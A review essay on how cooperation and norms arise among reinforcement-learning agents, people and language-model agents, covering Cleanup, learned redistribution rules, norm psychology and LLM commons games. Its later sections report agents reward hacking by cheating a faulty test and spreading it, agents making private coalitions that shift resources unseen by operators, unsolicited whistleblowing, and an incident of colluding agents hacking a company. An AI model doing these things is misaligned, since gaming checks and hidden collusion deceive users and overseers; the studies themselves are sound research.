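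McKee, Hughes and colleagues (2021), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups*, put 120 people in 24 groups of five. Each group played 14 two-minute episodes of Cleanup. In the seven "identifiable" episodes, every player had a different colour, and bars on the screen showed how much each had cleaned recently. In the seven "anonymous" episodes, the other four players looked alike, and each player saw only their own bar. Half the groups started with the identifiable episodes and half with the anonymous ones. Players got £15 plus half a penny per point.

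The researchers also trained 120 independent learners for each condition. Besides apples, these agents had an internal reward for reputation:

$$u_i = -\alpha\max(\bar c - c_i, 0) - \beta\max(c_i - \bar c, 0)$$

Here $c_i$ is a running total of the agent's recent cleaning, which fades by 3 per cent a step, and $\bar c$ is the group's average. $\alpha$ averaged about 2.7 and $\beta$ about 0.18. An agent whose total is 1 below the group's average therefore loses about 2.7 points at every step, more than an apple is worth, while an agent 1 above it loses only about 0.18.

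| Average per episode | People, identifiable | People, anonymous | Agents, identifiable | Agents, anonymous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective return | 1,227 | 982 | 604 | 339 |
| Steps spent cleaning | 396 | 337 | 422 | 299 |
| Turn-taking (0 to 1) | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Territoriality (0 to 1) | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.58 |

All four measures moved in the same direction for people and agents. Only the relative changes can be compared, not the absolute numbers, because people played longer episodes in which apples grew back faster. These changes were much larger for the agents. Being identifiable raised the return by 25 per cent for people and 78 per cent for agents. Hughes, Zhu and colleagues (2025) reinterpret the same experiment in *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* and write that anonymity "destroys" human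 cooperation. That is too strong, because anonymous groups of people still did 85 per cent as much cleaning as identifiable ones.

The evidence that people took turns is also weaker than it looks. The turn-taking score rises with the number of turns others have taken in the river since a player's last one, from 0 for none to 1 for four or more. If five equally active players entered the river in random order, the score would average about 0.59. Agents scored clearly higher than that when they were identifiable, but people scored close to it whether or not they were identifiable. Still, groups of people that took turns more earned more, and in a statistical analysis by McKee and colleagues, turn-taking accounted for 71 of the 245 points that people gained from being identifiable.

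Hughes and colleagues suggest that turn-taking is easier to discover than dividing the river into territories. When a cleaner walks back to the orchard, the river soon fills with waste, which reliably signals to the others that someone has to take over the cleaning. An agent exploring at random almost never stays in one small patch long enough to learn that territories would work.

The designers gave the agents both a concern for reputation and the knowledge that cleaning earns it. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge the second as a limitation. They also argue that rival models, such as inequity aversion, would not predict the effect of anonymity because those models don't depend on who did what. Their own formula doesn't either, since it uses only the agent's own total and the group's average. Anonymity affected the agents because the researchers gave them worse information about how much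 others had cleaned. In the 2021 account, agents in the anonymous condition registered cleaning only within nine squares, so an agent eating in the orchard could miss much of the work at the river, which would shrink its penalty for idleness.

The human experiment is similarly ambiguous because it changed the colours and the bars together. It can't show whether people cleaned more because others could recognise them or because everyone could see how much each person cleaned. In a questionnaire, 94 per cent said they had paid attention to the five bars, and people reported more concern about what others thought of their cleaning when they themselves were identifiable.

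The comparison also leaves out how cooperation starts. Each agent trained for 100 million steps, or 100,000 episodes, while people showed no significant improvement over their seven episodes in either condition, so they apparently arrived with most of what they needed. People also faced an easier version of the dilemma, with the greed motive for defecting but not the fear motive. Someone who cleaned while the others did little still collected about 150 apples, compared with 110 per person when nobody cleaned.

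### A sharing rule that people voted for

Learning systems can also design institutions for people. Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, trained one to divide the proceeds of an investment game. It had to find a division that real players would vote for, whereas the planner that learned taxes set them for artificial agents.

Four people play online. In each round, one "head" player gets 10 coins and the other three get an equal number each, between 2 and 10. Players can put coins into a shared pot, which grows by 60 per cent, and a redistribution rule then divides it. The researchers compared their learned rule with three familiar ones:

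- **Strict egalitarian:** everyone gets an equal share.
- **Libertarian:** everyone gets back 1.6 times what they put in.
- **Liberal egalitarian:** everyone is paid in proportion to the fraction of their own coins that they put in.

Suppose the head player puts in 5 of 10 coins and the other three each put in both of their coins, which makes a pot of 17.6. Under the strict egalitarian rule, everyone gets 4.4. Under the libertarian rule, the head player gets 8 and the others get 3.2 each. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the head player gets about 2.5 and the others get about 5 each. The head player then ends the round with about 7.5 coins and would have done better to keep all 10. A rule that favours poorer players can therefore leave them with a smaller pot to share, because it gives the head player a reason to contribute less.

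Because training the system directly on people would have taken too long, Koster and colleagues trained neural networks to imitate earlier players, using data from about 4,000 people. They assumed that a player tends to vote for whichever rule paid the player more relative to their starting coins, and used reinforcement learning to find a rule that won the most votes from the simulated players. They then tested the rule on new people, added the results to the data and repeated the process.

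In the final tests, groups played ten rounds under each of two rules and then voted. The more votes a rule got, the more likely the group was to play four further rounds under it.

| Rival | Votes for the learned rule |
|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 66.2% of 776 |
| Libertarian | 60.8% of 740 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 54.5% of 1,744 |
| Rule trained on selfish simulated players | 57.2% of 736 |
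| Human referees | 62.4% of 244 |

The referees were former players who had practised for about an hour and earned £2 for each vote they won. They tended to reward the poorer players too little for giving most of what they had.

The learned rule pays people according to how much of their own money they contribute, but pays almost nothing to anyone who contributes less than about half. It combines the liberal egalitarian rule with a penalty for free-riding. It did not beat the liberal egalitarian rule in the most unequal games, where the head player had 10 coins and the others had 2 or 4 each. It got 47.4 per cent of the votes in those games, and the difference between the two rules was not reliable. According to *Deep mechanism design*, when all players started with the same amount, the learned rule overpaid generous players, presumably because this taught them sooner that contributing was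 worthwhile.

The rule trained on selfish simulated players is the most informative comparison for anyone using such agents as models of people. It paid mainly the three poorer players, who hold most of the votes. When real people played, the richest player in each group responded by no longer contributing, which left everyone worse off, including the majority whose votes the rule was meant to win. With equal starting amounts, the two rules were about equally popular. Selfish learners were therefore an adequate stand-in for people only when everyone started with the same amount.

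Koster and colleagues warn that maximising votes could let a majority exploit a minority. Their game limits this danger because the most likely victim is the richest player, whose money the others need. A minority that had nothing the majority needed would not have this protection.

### Keeping a shared pool from running out

In that game, each round starts afresh. Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, studied a pool that people can exhaust. The pool starts at its maximum of 200 units. In each round, an allocator divides units among four players. Each player keeps some as earnings and returns the rest, which grows by 40 per cent.

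To keep the pool full, players have to return $1/1.4$, or about 71 per cent, of what they get. A player who receives 50 units can return about 36 and keep 14 in every round. Keeping all 50 earns the player more in that round but shrinks the pool for everyone.

In the first experiment, 40 groups played under each of four allocation rules for up to 40 rounds. Under equal shares, free-riding exhausted the pool in 95 per cent of games. When shares were proportional to what each player had just returned, 60 per cent of games lasted, but never with all four players still taking part, because a player who returned nothing received nothing in the next round and could never return anything again. Under an even mixture of the two rules, 30 per cent of games lasted.

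The fourth rule came from a system trained with simulated people, this time to maximise the players' total earnings. Under this rule, 65 per cent of games lasted, more than half of them with all four players. Total earnings were about 150 per cent higher than under the proportional rule, and the Gini coefficient was about 0.2 instead of nearly 0.4.

The system had learned to exclude people who returned nothing, usually for one to five rounds, and then to make them a generous offer. It also shared more equally when the pool was fuller. Koster and colleagues condensed this into a simple formula. When the pool holds $R$ units and player $i$ made a fraction $s_i$ of the last round's returns, the player gets

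$$e_i = w\,\frac{R}{4} + (1-w)\,R\,s_i, \qquad w = \left(\frac{R}{200}\right)^{22}$$

When the pool is full, $w$ is 1 and everyone gets 50 units. When it holds 190 units, $w$ is about 0.32, so a player who returned nothing gets about 15. That player gets about 4 at 180 units and practically nothing at 100. Cooperative players therefore rebuild the pool first, and the others can rejoin once it is large enough to give them a proper share.

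In a second experiment, the formula produced about as much as the learned system, with less inequality. A retrained system later earned the players more than the formula did, but again shared the money less equally. Players preferred the formula and rated it fairer and easier to understand. They may have preferred it partly because its workings were explained to them, while players under the learned system were told only that it aimed to make them all as much money as possible.

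Both studies used small stakes and short games. The 2022 study paid at most £8 for 20 to 30 minutes, and the 2025 study about £15 an hour. The players were strangers recruited online in Britain and the United States. They couldn't talk, punish each other or take more than the allocator gave them, so the games left out much of what makes a real commons hard to manage. People might respond differently to a rule that governed their income for years. Inexperience seems a smaller problem, because when groups played three games in a row, their earnings grew under the learned system and fell under the proportional rule.

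These studies also don't explain where people's willingness to cooperate comes from. The simulated players copied it from human data, and the learning system found a rule that made good use of it.

### Punishment with a reason attached

People manage some dilemmas without an allocator by punishing each other. *Punish and Voice* tested whether also stating the norm helps. Groups of four played a public goods game for 30 rounds, contributing up to 20 units each time. In the middle ten rounds, some groups could pay 1 unit to take 3 from another member. Others could send a message saying how much one should contribute and why, and a third set could do both.

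In the last five of those rounds, contributions averaged 10.7 units with punishment alone, 9.9 with messages alone and 14.5 with both. Groups with both tools punished less than a fifth as often as groups that could only punish. The sizes of these differences are uncertain because each condition had twelve groups. The groups with punishment alone had also contributed somewhat less before the tools became available.

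Simulated agents in the same game showed a similar pattern, but the researchers had programmed them with a "normative drive" that grew stronger when they saw others state, follow or enforce the norm. The match shows that such a drive could account for what people did. Whether people have a separate drive of this kind, and whether they inherit it, is disputed.

### Do people inherit a psychology of norms?

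Many evolutionary researchers think people inherit psychological mechanisms specialised for norms. In an influential version of this view, Sripada and Stich propose that one mechanism detects local norms and works out what they require, while another stores them and motivates people to follow them and punish violations. In their account, the norms themselves come from culture.

Supporters point out that every known society has norms and that children show normative behaviour early. Three-year-olds protest when a puppet does something the "wrong" way, and six-year-olds will give something up to punish an unfair division between two other people. Adults tip in restaurants they will never visit again, and in laboratory games they pay to punish strangers.

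In *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, Heyes (2023) argues that people don't need a specialised inherited mechanism to have norms. Societies with similar problems and similar general abilities could arrive at norms independently. Reading is also important in many societies, yet far too recent for people to have evolved a dedicated mechanism for it. Early development is evidence of inheritance only if children know more than they could have learned by that age, and they can learn from the attitudes that adults constantly reveal through remarks and emotional reactions.

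Heyes also cites evidence that general learning explains much of people's normative behaviour. When people hear that others share their judgement of a face or a piece of music, the brain's reward system responds, as it does to food or money. People also tend to treat what is common as what is right. For example, children who are told that a group usually listens to one kind of music disapprove of a member who prefers another. If people had a mechanism specialised for detecting obligations, they should not confuse what is common with what is right so easily.

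Heyes accepts that people can want to punish for its own sake. But studies outside the laboratory suggest that people rarely punish on behalf of strangers, at a loss to themselves, when nobody is watching, and participants in an experiment know that the experimenter is watching. The urge to retaliate is also not unique to humans, since dominant chimpanzees punish those that steal their food.

In her alternative, people learn to comply with norms and enforce them through general processes that they share with other animals. The distinctively human part is explicit reasoning and talk about what is appropriate, which children acquire from the people around them. She calls this a "cognitive gadget", a mental skill that culture shaped and passes on, like reading.

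Kish Bar-On and Lamm (2023), in *Neither Human Normativity nor Human Groupness Are in Humanity's Genes*, agree with Heyes in rejecting inherited psychological machinery for norms. Monsó and Moore (2023), in *Normative Expectations in Human and Nonhuman Animals*, think her account leaves it unclear who counts as having norms. If learned compliance is enough, fruit flies might qualify, since females copy each other's choice of mates, which creates local traditions. If language is necessary, the definition excludes animals before anyone has studied them. They also ask how people got from "I do not like your behaviour" to "Your behaviour is inappropriate", which claims an authority beyond the speaker. Theories of inherited norm psychology offer an answer, and Monsó and Moore think Heyes still needs one.

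Other critics objected to Heyes's division between implicit and explicit processes. Heyes replied in *Rethinking Norm Psychology in Good Company* that the division still yields hypotheses that researchers can test against each other. She considers it an advantage that her theory has to explain how people get from one kind of process to the other. *A pluralistic framework for the psychology of norms* proposes "normative pluralism" as an alternative to existing theories based on reinforcement learning, specialised adaptations and other mechanisms.

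### Learning how to punish

People also differ in how they punish, and one experiment suggests that they adjust how they do so by watching others. In *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation*, Désilets, Brisson and colleagues (2026) asked 314 adults in Quebec how they would react to 17 violations, such as someone swearing at a daycare centre. Participants could do nothing, gossip about the person, avoid them or confront them. At first, they chose to do nothing 73 per cent of the time.

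They then guessed how other people had reacted to 22 different violations and saw the real answers. The researchers had selected the answers so that 15 of the 22 showed the same punishment, which was gossip for some participants, avoidance for others and confrontation for the rest. When participants judged the original 17 violations again, they were more likely than before to choose the punishment they had mostly seen. They had never seen anyone react to those violations, so they must have learned a general habit rather than just copied particular responses.

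This fits Heyes's emphasis on social learning, but an inherited mechanism for detecting local norms could produce the same result. The experiment also measured what people said they would do, minutes after they saw the examples, and some may have guessed its purpose. Nearly all of the 314 participants were white, and 293 were women.

### What a simulation can settle

The simulations bear on this dispute because their agents learn by general-purpose reinforcement. Sripada and Stich argued that the evidence was hard to explain without inherited norm mechanisms, and a simulation can weaken that argument by showing that something simpler is enough. Agents with no special mechanisms for norms have learned to recognise violators and to avoid a taboo food, which supports Heyes's view of compliance. They provide weaker support for her view of enforcement, because they punished others only after their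 designers had made punishment rewarding. Other agents learned from a public record which behaviour to punish, but they had a built-in motive to side with the group, which is closer to what her opponents propose.

Concern for reputation, aversion to inequality, payments and binding contracts can all get agents to clean the river, so showing that one of them is sufficient doesn't show that people use it or that it operated in human history. In simulations, selection can produce social rewards and a pointless taboo can speed up learning, but early human groups may not have met the conditions in those simulations. Evidence about history has to come from elsewhere, such as studies of how children acquire norms or how people in small-scale societies punish.

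Comparisons with people can at least rule out some mechanisms if the candidates predict different results. In Cleanup, McKee and colleagues changed the players' colours and the bars together, but researchers could vary them separately by keeping the colours and hiding the bars, or the reverse. If people cleaned just as much when they could see the group's average but not who had done what, a model based on that average would be enough. If they cleaned less, the model's agents would need some way to keep track of individuals.

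## Communities of language-model agents

The agents in most of the earlier simulations began with random policies and no information about people. Before its first game, a language model has already been trained on a vast amount of human writing, including published accounts of the experiments that researchers now run on it. If a group of such agents starts to conserve a resource or keep promises, the agents may be reproducing a norm from their training text instead of developing it together.

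Language-model agents learn differently from reinforcement-learning agents. A program describes the situation to the model in words and turns the model's reply into an action. In most of these experiments, the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) stay fixed, so an agent's behaviour changes only because its prompt now includes what happened earlier. Whatever the agents learn from each other therefore adds to a policy that a company had already trained.

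### Letters that nobody prescribed

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) tests whether language-model agents can settle on a convention. At each step, a program picks two of 24 agents at random, and each of the two names one of ten letters. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five encounters, and its prompt doesn't mention that it belongs to a population. Populations converged on a single letter with all four models tested, and by about the 15th round with three of them.

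Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, objected that the models may already have learned what to do from their training data. They showed the rules of the game to 14 models and asked whether these resembled any known theory. Most models' answers identified a coordination game and said that the best move after a success is to repeat it. An agent that reproduces training material about such games would look just like one that discovers a convention.

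*Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) gives several reasons to think the conventions were new. The letters are equivalent, so the agents could not have learned from any text which one to choose. The models also assumed they faced a single opponent. If every pair had stuck to the first letter it agreed on, different pairs would have kept different letters and the population would never have converged.

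The agents' choices support this second point. When they could choose only Q or M, agents built on Llama 3.1 repeated a letter after a success 99.4 per cent of the time and switched after a failure 97.3 per cent of the time. If they had always followed this rule, two agents that failed to match would have swapped letters, and the number of agents using each letter would not have changed. Agreement must therefore have come from how the agents weighed longer histories.

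Those histories also produced a bias that the agents lacked at the start. An agent with no memory chose M 50.8 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance, but by its third encounter it chose M 56.3 per cent of the time. An agent that had played M and met Q, then played Q and met M, chose M next 85 per cent of the time. An agent with the same history but with M and Q swapped chose Q only 45 per cent of the time. Populations therefore tended to settle on M, which nobody could have predicted from the agents' first choices.

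Another test is to disturb a convention once it has formed, as Flint Ashery and colleagues did by adding agents that always played the other letter. The share of these agents needed to convert the rest ranged from 2 to 67 per cent, depending on the model and the letter. A model that was only repeating the rule "stick with what works" should not have switched.

This evidence is fairly convincing for conventions, but the method depends on having equivalent options. Sharing and hoarding aren't equivalent, and human writing is full of opinions about which is better. Flint Ashery and colleagues had this problem with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other may refuse. In informal trials, most models cited the published literature as the basis for their choices. For norms of this kind, Barrie and Törnberg suggest using a game that can't have been in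 any model's training data, examining the model's internal workings or controlling what it is trained on. NormGym's arbitrary café rules come close to the first suggestion, but they test whether a newcomer can learn a norm, not whether a group can create one.

### A lake that five agents share

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a commons game played in ordinary language. In the fishing version, five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches privately, see what everyone took, and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to the 100-ton limit. If fewer than 5 tons are left, the fishery collapses permanently.

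A full lake can support a total catch of 50 tons a month, or 10 per agent. If each agent takes 12 tons, the 40 remaining tons grow back to only 80, and the sustainable catch falls to 8 tons per agent. Two other versions use the same arithmetic for a pasture and a polluted river.

Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models, with five runs of up to 12 months in each version. GPT-4o sustained the resource for the full year in 53 per cent of runs, Claude 3 Opus in 47 per cent and GPT-4 Turbo in 40 per cent. Most of the other models never did, and the smallest exhausted the resource in the first month. When the researchers prevented the more successful models from communicating, overuse rose by about 22 per cent.

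The agents' restraint was also fragile. In one experiment, four GPT-4o agents had three months to establish a sustainable routine before a fifth joined them with instructions to maximise its own profit. The survival rate fell from 53 to 33 per cent. In one successful run, the newcomer took a large catch at first, then cut back after the others discussed the catch with it.

In another experiment, Piatti and colleagues added a sentence to each agent's memory, warning that if everyone took more than a certain amount, the resource would shrink the next month. Groups then lasted four months longer on average. The researchers attribute this to universalization, the moral habit of asking what would happen if everybody did the same. But the sentence also gave the agents the sustainable limit, which they needed help working out, because a model choosing a catch on its own picked a sustainable one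 at most 30 per cent of the time. The experiment can't separate the effect of the moral principle from the effect of the number.

Poor arithmetic is less likely to explain why newer models fail. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) covers eleven models in a similar game. Several answered questions about the resource almost perfectly but still exhausted it early. The language models that Guo and colleagues tested in Harvest also eventually ate the last apple.

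*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) comes closest to replicating GovSim on recent models. Rehm tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, for five runs each. The lake works as in GovSim, but each agent now needs seven units of fish per round and drops out permanently if it can't cover a shortfall from its savings. With plenty of fish, at least one agent lasted all 12 rounds in 72.5 per cent of runs, and no agents starved in 52.5 per cent. The starvation rule makes the game harder, so these figures don't show whether newer models are better at conserving fish.

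Rehm also let agents write laws as short computer programs and vote on them. When fish were plentiful, the share of runs that lasted without starvation rose to 75 per cent, but the increase was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. When the lake could no longer feed all five agents, laws made almost no difference (2.5 per cent of runs lasted, compared with none without laws). Agents often proposed expelling a member, which would have saved the rest, but then voted the proposal down.

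The ballot's description of a law affected whether it passed. In a controlled test, the same expulsion law passed 8 per cent of the time when the ballot named the member who would have to leave, and 55 per cent of the time when the expulsion would take effect only in a later crisis. Giving the community a reserve of 100 units at the start raised its success rate from 2.5 to 27.5 per cent, nearly always because the agents shared the reserve without expelling anyone. The agents wrote these laws themselves, but which ones they enacted depended on the ballot and the reserve, which the designer had chosen.

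### Generosity across generations

Vallinder and Hughes tested whether cooperation builds up over time in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024). Twelve agents start with 10 units each and meet in pairs for 12 rounds. In each pair, one agent, the donor, may give any amount to the other, who receives double. The same two agents never meet again, so a donor can benefit only if others learn of its generosity. Each donor sees what the recipient gave last time, what that recipient's partner had given before, and so on for up to three steps.

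After the game, the richer half of the agents survive. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and write their own before the next generation plays. The researchers ran ten generations five times with each of three models. Giving rose with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, showed no reliable rise with Gemini 1.5 Flash and declined with GPT-4o. One Claude agent in the first generation planned to start by giving 40 per cent of its resources. One in the tenth planned to start with 62 per cent and had an elaborate formula for giving less to ungenerous agents.

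Even among Claude agents, cooperation depended on how much the first generation gave. In the three runs where cooperation grew, the first generation gave between 50 and 54 per cent on average, compared with 44 and 47 per cent in the two runs where it failed.

When the researchers let donors spend some of their resources to destroy twice that amount of a recipient's, Claude agents ended up richer even though they punished in only 0.06 per cent of encounters. Gemini agents punished in 14 per cent of encounters and became much poorer.

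Selection may not explain the growth in giving. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors they learned from, and new GPT-4o agents were often less so. If a model makes its strategy a little kinder with each revision, giving will rise even if generous agents have no advantage. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that they can't rule this out. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) describes a way to check by adding a neutral condition, where strategies pass from one generation to the next without selection. Any drift in that condition must come from the model. The designers or the training data would then have supplied the generosity, and evolution would only have given it time to appear.

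### Do better reasoners free-ride more?

Reasoning models write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compares these models with ordinary ones from the same companies. In its public goods game, the pot doubles and four players share it equally, so contributors get back only half of each point they put in. The table shows how often each model cooperated in 100 single-round trials, with the ordinary model before the slash and the reasoning version after it.

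| Models | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o / o1 | 95 / 16 | 96 / 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash / Flash Thinking | 96 / 3 | 100 / 2 |
| DeepSeek V3 / R1 | 3 / 0 | 23 / 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet / with extended thinking | 100 / 96 | 99 / 93 |

These pairs may differ in more than reasoning, so Li and Shirado also made GPT-4o reason in steps. Its cooperation rate in the public goods game fell from 96 to 33 per cent with 15 steps. Over ten rounds, groups of four GPT-4o agents earned 3,932 points on average, while groups of four o1 agents earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its GPT-4o partners by free-riding on them, and these partners contributed less often as the rounds went on.

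More reasoning doesn't always mean more free-riding. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), seven agents played a public goods game for 15 rounds, choosing each round between a group that allowed rewards and punishments and one that didn't. Of two early reasoning models, o1-mini contributed a quarter of its money or less in 69 per cent of cases and o1-preview in 51 per cent, while four ordinary models never did. o3-mini did so in 7 per cent of cases at its low reasoning setting, none at medium and 30 per cent at high. Three of the ordinary models enforced cooperation almost entirely with rewards, and the fourth, GPT-4o-mini, used rewards about twice as much as punishments, whereas people in the original experiment punished more than they rewarded.

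By 2026 the contrast between reasoning and ordinary models had largely disappeared, because the ordinary models had stopped cooperating too. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that all six recent models it tested defected in single-round dilemmas, with or without reasoning. The earlier models' cooperation may have reflected how people describe decent behaviour, while the newer models calculate what the game rewards.

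The same models cooperated much more when they had an incentive to. Tewolde and colleagues tested repeated play, reputations, a mediator that plays on behalf of agents that delegate to it, and contracts that transfer payoffs. Contracts and mediation worked best. Repeated play worked much less well when partners kept changing. As in the simulated contracts of Christoffersen and colleagues, the program enforced every agreement, so the agents never had to arrange enforcement themselves.

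Developers can also train the model itself to be moral. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (2025), Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi fine-tuned a language model by reinforcement learning on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with moral rewards like those they had given much simpler agents. The training could undo a selfish strategy the model had learned, and some moral strategies carried over to other simple games. With this method, developers write the norm into the reward, where anyone can inspect it. But Tewolde and colleagues point out that such methods depend on users or companies choosing to apply them, and a company whose agent profits from others' restraint may choose not to.

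### Coding agents that share one machine

In all these games, the dilemma is the whole task. *SCARCE* (Kumar, Abebe and colleagues, 2026) is closer to real work, because the agents have a job to do and happen to need the same equipment. Each of five coding agents has to rebuild a program from its executable file and documentation, usually within 25 minutes. An agent can inspect the original program, compile code and run tests only on one shared machine, which serves one agent at a time. After each of up to four tasks, the agent receives its result and writes a report for its own later use.

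The agents divide the machine's time by negotiating in rounds:

1. Each agent states the place in the queue it wants, for how long, and how many of its 1,000 credits it bids.
2. It explains its request to the others.
3. It may exchange private messages with any of them.
4. Each agent votes on the order and the length of the slots, and a scheduler combines the votes.

Time spent waiting in the queue counts against an agent's deadline, but time spent negotiating does not. Agents are prompted to treat bids as the main basis for the order, so any other principle they follow is their own addition.

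Following the economist Douglass North, Kumar and colleagues define an emergent institution as a rule, norm or commitment that the agents devise themselves and that lasts beyond the round in which it arose, shaping how they later divide the resource. Bidding does not qualify because the environment supplies it, and neither does a favour that nobody mentions again, because it does not last. One agent's proposal to break ties by ranking tasks by their identification numbers qualified once another agent cited it as an established rule.

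They sorted negotiating behaviour into 21 categories and had language models classify the agents' conduct in more than 1,500 recorded trajectories. The table lists some of these behaviours, with the percentage of rounds in which each of eight models showed them during a single task. A round can count in several rows.

| Behaviour | Opus 5 | GLM-5.3 | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Kimi K2.6 | Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.6 Luna | gpt-oss-120b |
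|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanging favours | 19 | 18 | 21 | 13 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Forming coalitions | 14 | 27 | 16 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Protecting a reputation | 30 | 6 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Making rules for later | 19 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Excluding others through a coalition | 2 | 0 | 6 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Letting the shortest job go first | 44 | 26 | 50 | 32 | 41 | 29 | 14 | 15 |

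Only the first five rows count as institutional. The four models on the left, all recent flagships, built lasting relationships on top of the auction. The older flagship, Kimi K2.6, and the three smaller models mostly relied on familiar scheduling rules. Age alone can't explain the difference, because GPT-5.6 Luna is recent but small. Size alone doesn't explain it either, according to Kumar and colleagues, but eight models are too few to separate the effects of age and size.

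Some agents gave up a better slot to keep an earlier promise. One explained that "a commitment that only holds when it's free isn't a commitment". However, coalitions from early rounds sometimes broke down into bidding wars.

With GLM-5.3, agents that could remember earlier rounds exchanged favours in 18 per cent of rounds and formed coalitions in 27 per cent, while agents without that memory did neither. This is partly true by definition, since an agent can't honour a deal it has forgotten. But agents without memory didn't even use the language of reputation and loyalty, which suggests that these were more than stock phrases.

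Memory can also undermine cooperation, because a record of past rounds preserves grudges as well as promises, but the effect varies by model. *The Memory Curse* (2026) reports results for models that saw between zero and 80 past rounds of a social dilemma. In one game, gpt-oss-20b cooperated 99 per cent of the time when it saw one past round and 25 per cent when it saw 80, while Gemma 3 almost always cooperated, however many rounds it saw.

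Kumar and colleagues also varied what the agents started with. An agent with 500 extra credits got the first slot in 45 per cent of rounds while most of its budget remained. Once the budget was nearly gone, it got the first slot in only 11 per cent of rounds, below the 20 per cent expected by chance. Agents short of time bid more than the others during the first two tasks. By the third they bid less, apparently because they had learned to recognise when too little time remained to finish.

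Agents rarely formed exclusionary coalitions, in which an agent gives a slot to its ally over another agent with a similar request. Only GLM-5.2 played two rivals off against each other by telling them inconsistent stories, and it did so in under 1 per cent of rounds. Kumar and colleagues haven't established whether the institutions helped the group finish more work.

Their definition excludes rules that the environment supplies, but not rules that the models learned from their training text. Taking turns, returning favours and keeping one's word are very common ideas in human writing. The agents weren't told to follow these norms, and they chose when to apply them and to whom. That is a contribution, but a much smaller one than inventing the norms.

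### How cheating spreads

Groups can also pick up bad habits. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave coding agents problems that each had one faulty test. Correct code failed this test, and agents could pass it only by cheating in a way the instructions forbade. An honest agent could accept the failure or report the faulty test. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them built on GPT-5.6 Luna.

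Agents working alone cheated 7 per cent of the time. In teams that shared a record of past work, 94 per cent of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. When an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 34 per cent of the agents who saw a cheat still cheated. Agents seem to have learned from the record both that cheating was allowed and how to do it. No agent punished another for being honest, so the cheating was closer to imitation than to an enforced norm.

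Much of the initial cheating was due to the designer's wording. When Vaid told agents working alone that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 cheated before seeing anyone else's work. Without that sentence, 4 of 68 did.

Vaid then linked agents into networks of 256, where each agent saw the unlabelled work of six neighbours. A single planted agent cheated in every round. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. After three more rounds, cheating had reached 30 per cent of agents, but only 12 per cent when planted honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test. In smaller teams, warnings were much less effective once the record contained an accepted cheat, and 82 per cent of agents still cheated.

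Models differed sharply. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see that a cheat had been accepted. Some models also report misconduct to outsiders. *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* describes tests in which agents came across staged wrongdoing and could disclose it, for instance to a regulator, without the user's instruction or knowledge. Model families varied widely in how often they did so. These agents acquire a norm about wrongdoing in training, before they join any group, and the group can strengthen or weaken it.

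### Who the norms serve

A norm can benefit the agents that follow it and harm everyone else. Suppose two companies' agents set prices, and each company earns most by undercutting the other, but both earn more if neither undercuts than if both do. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which keeping prices high counts as cooperation. Collusion raises the agents' collective return because that measure excludes what customers lose by paying higher prices.

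Patience, reputation and contracts can sustain collusion in a cartel as well as cooperation in a fishery. Vallinder and Hughes therefore ask how to build agents that evolve cooperation when it benefits society but refuse to collude against people. Their donor game can't test whether agents make this distinction, because the agents' actions affect nobody outside the game.

In *SCARCE*, the coding agents' standing agreements to take turns resemble bid rotation, in which supposed competitors agree in advance who will win each auction. Such agreements can shift access to the machine from one user to another without anyone's approval. When an agent gives up its slot to honour a deal, its own user has to wait because of a promise the user never made. Kumar and colleagues warn that if advanced agents form coalitions that cheaper ones can't join, the cheaper agents' users may be at a lasting disadvantage.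 The operator may not notice, because the agents make many of these agreements in private messages and the auction appears to run as designed.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines a 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents developed shared conventions and held each other to their commitments while hacking another company.
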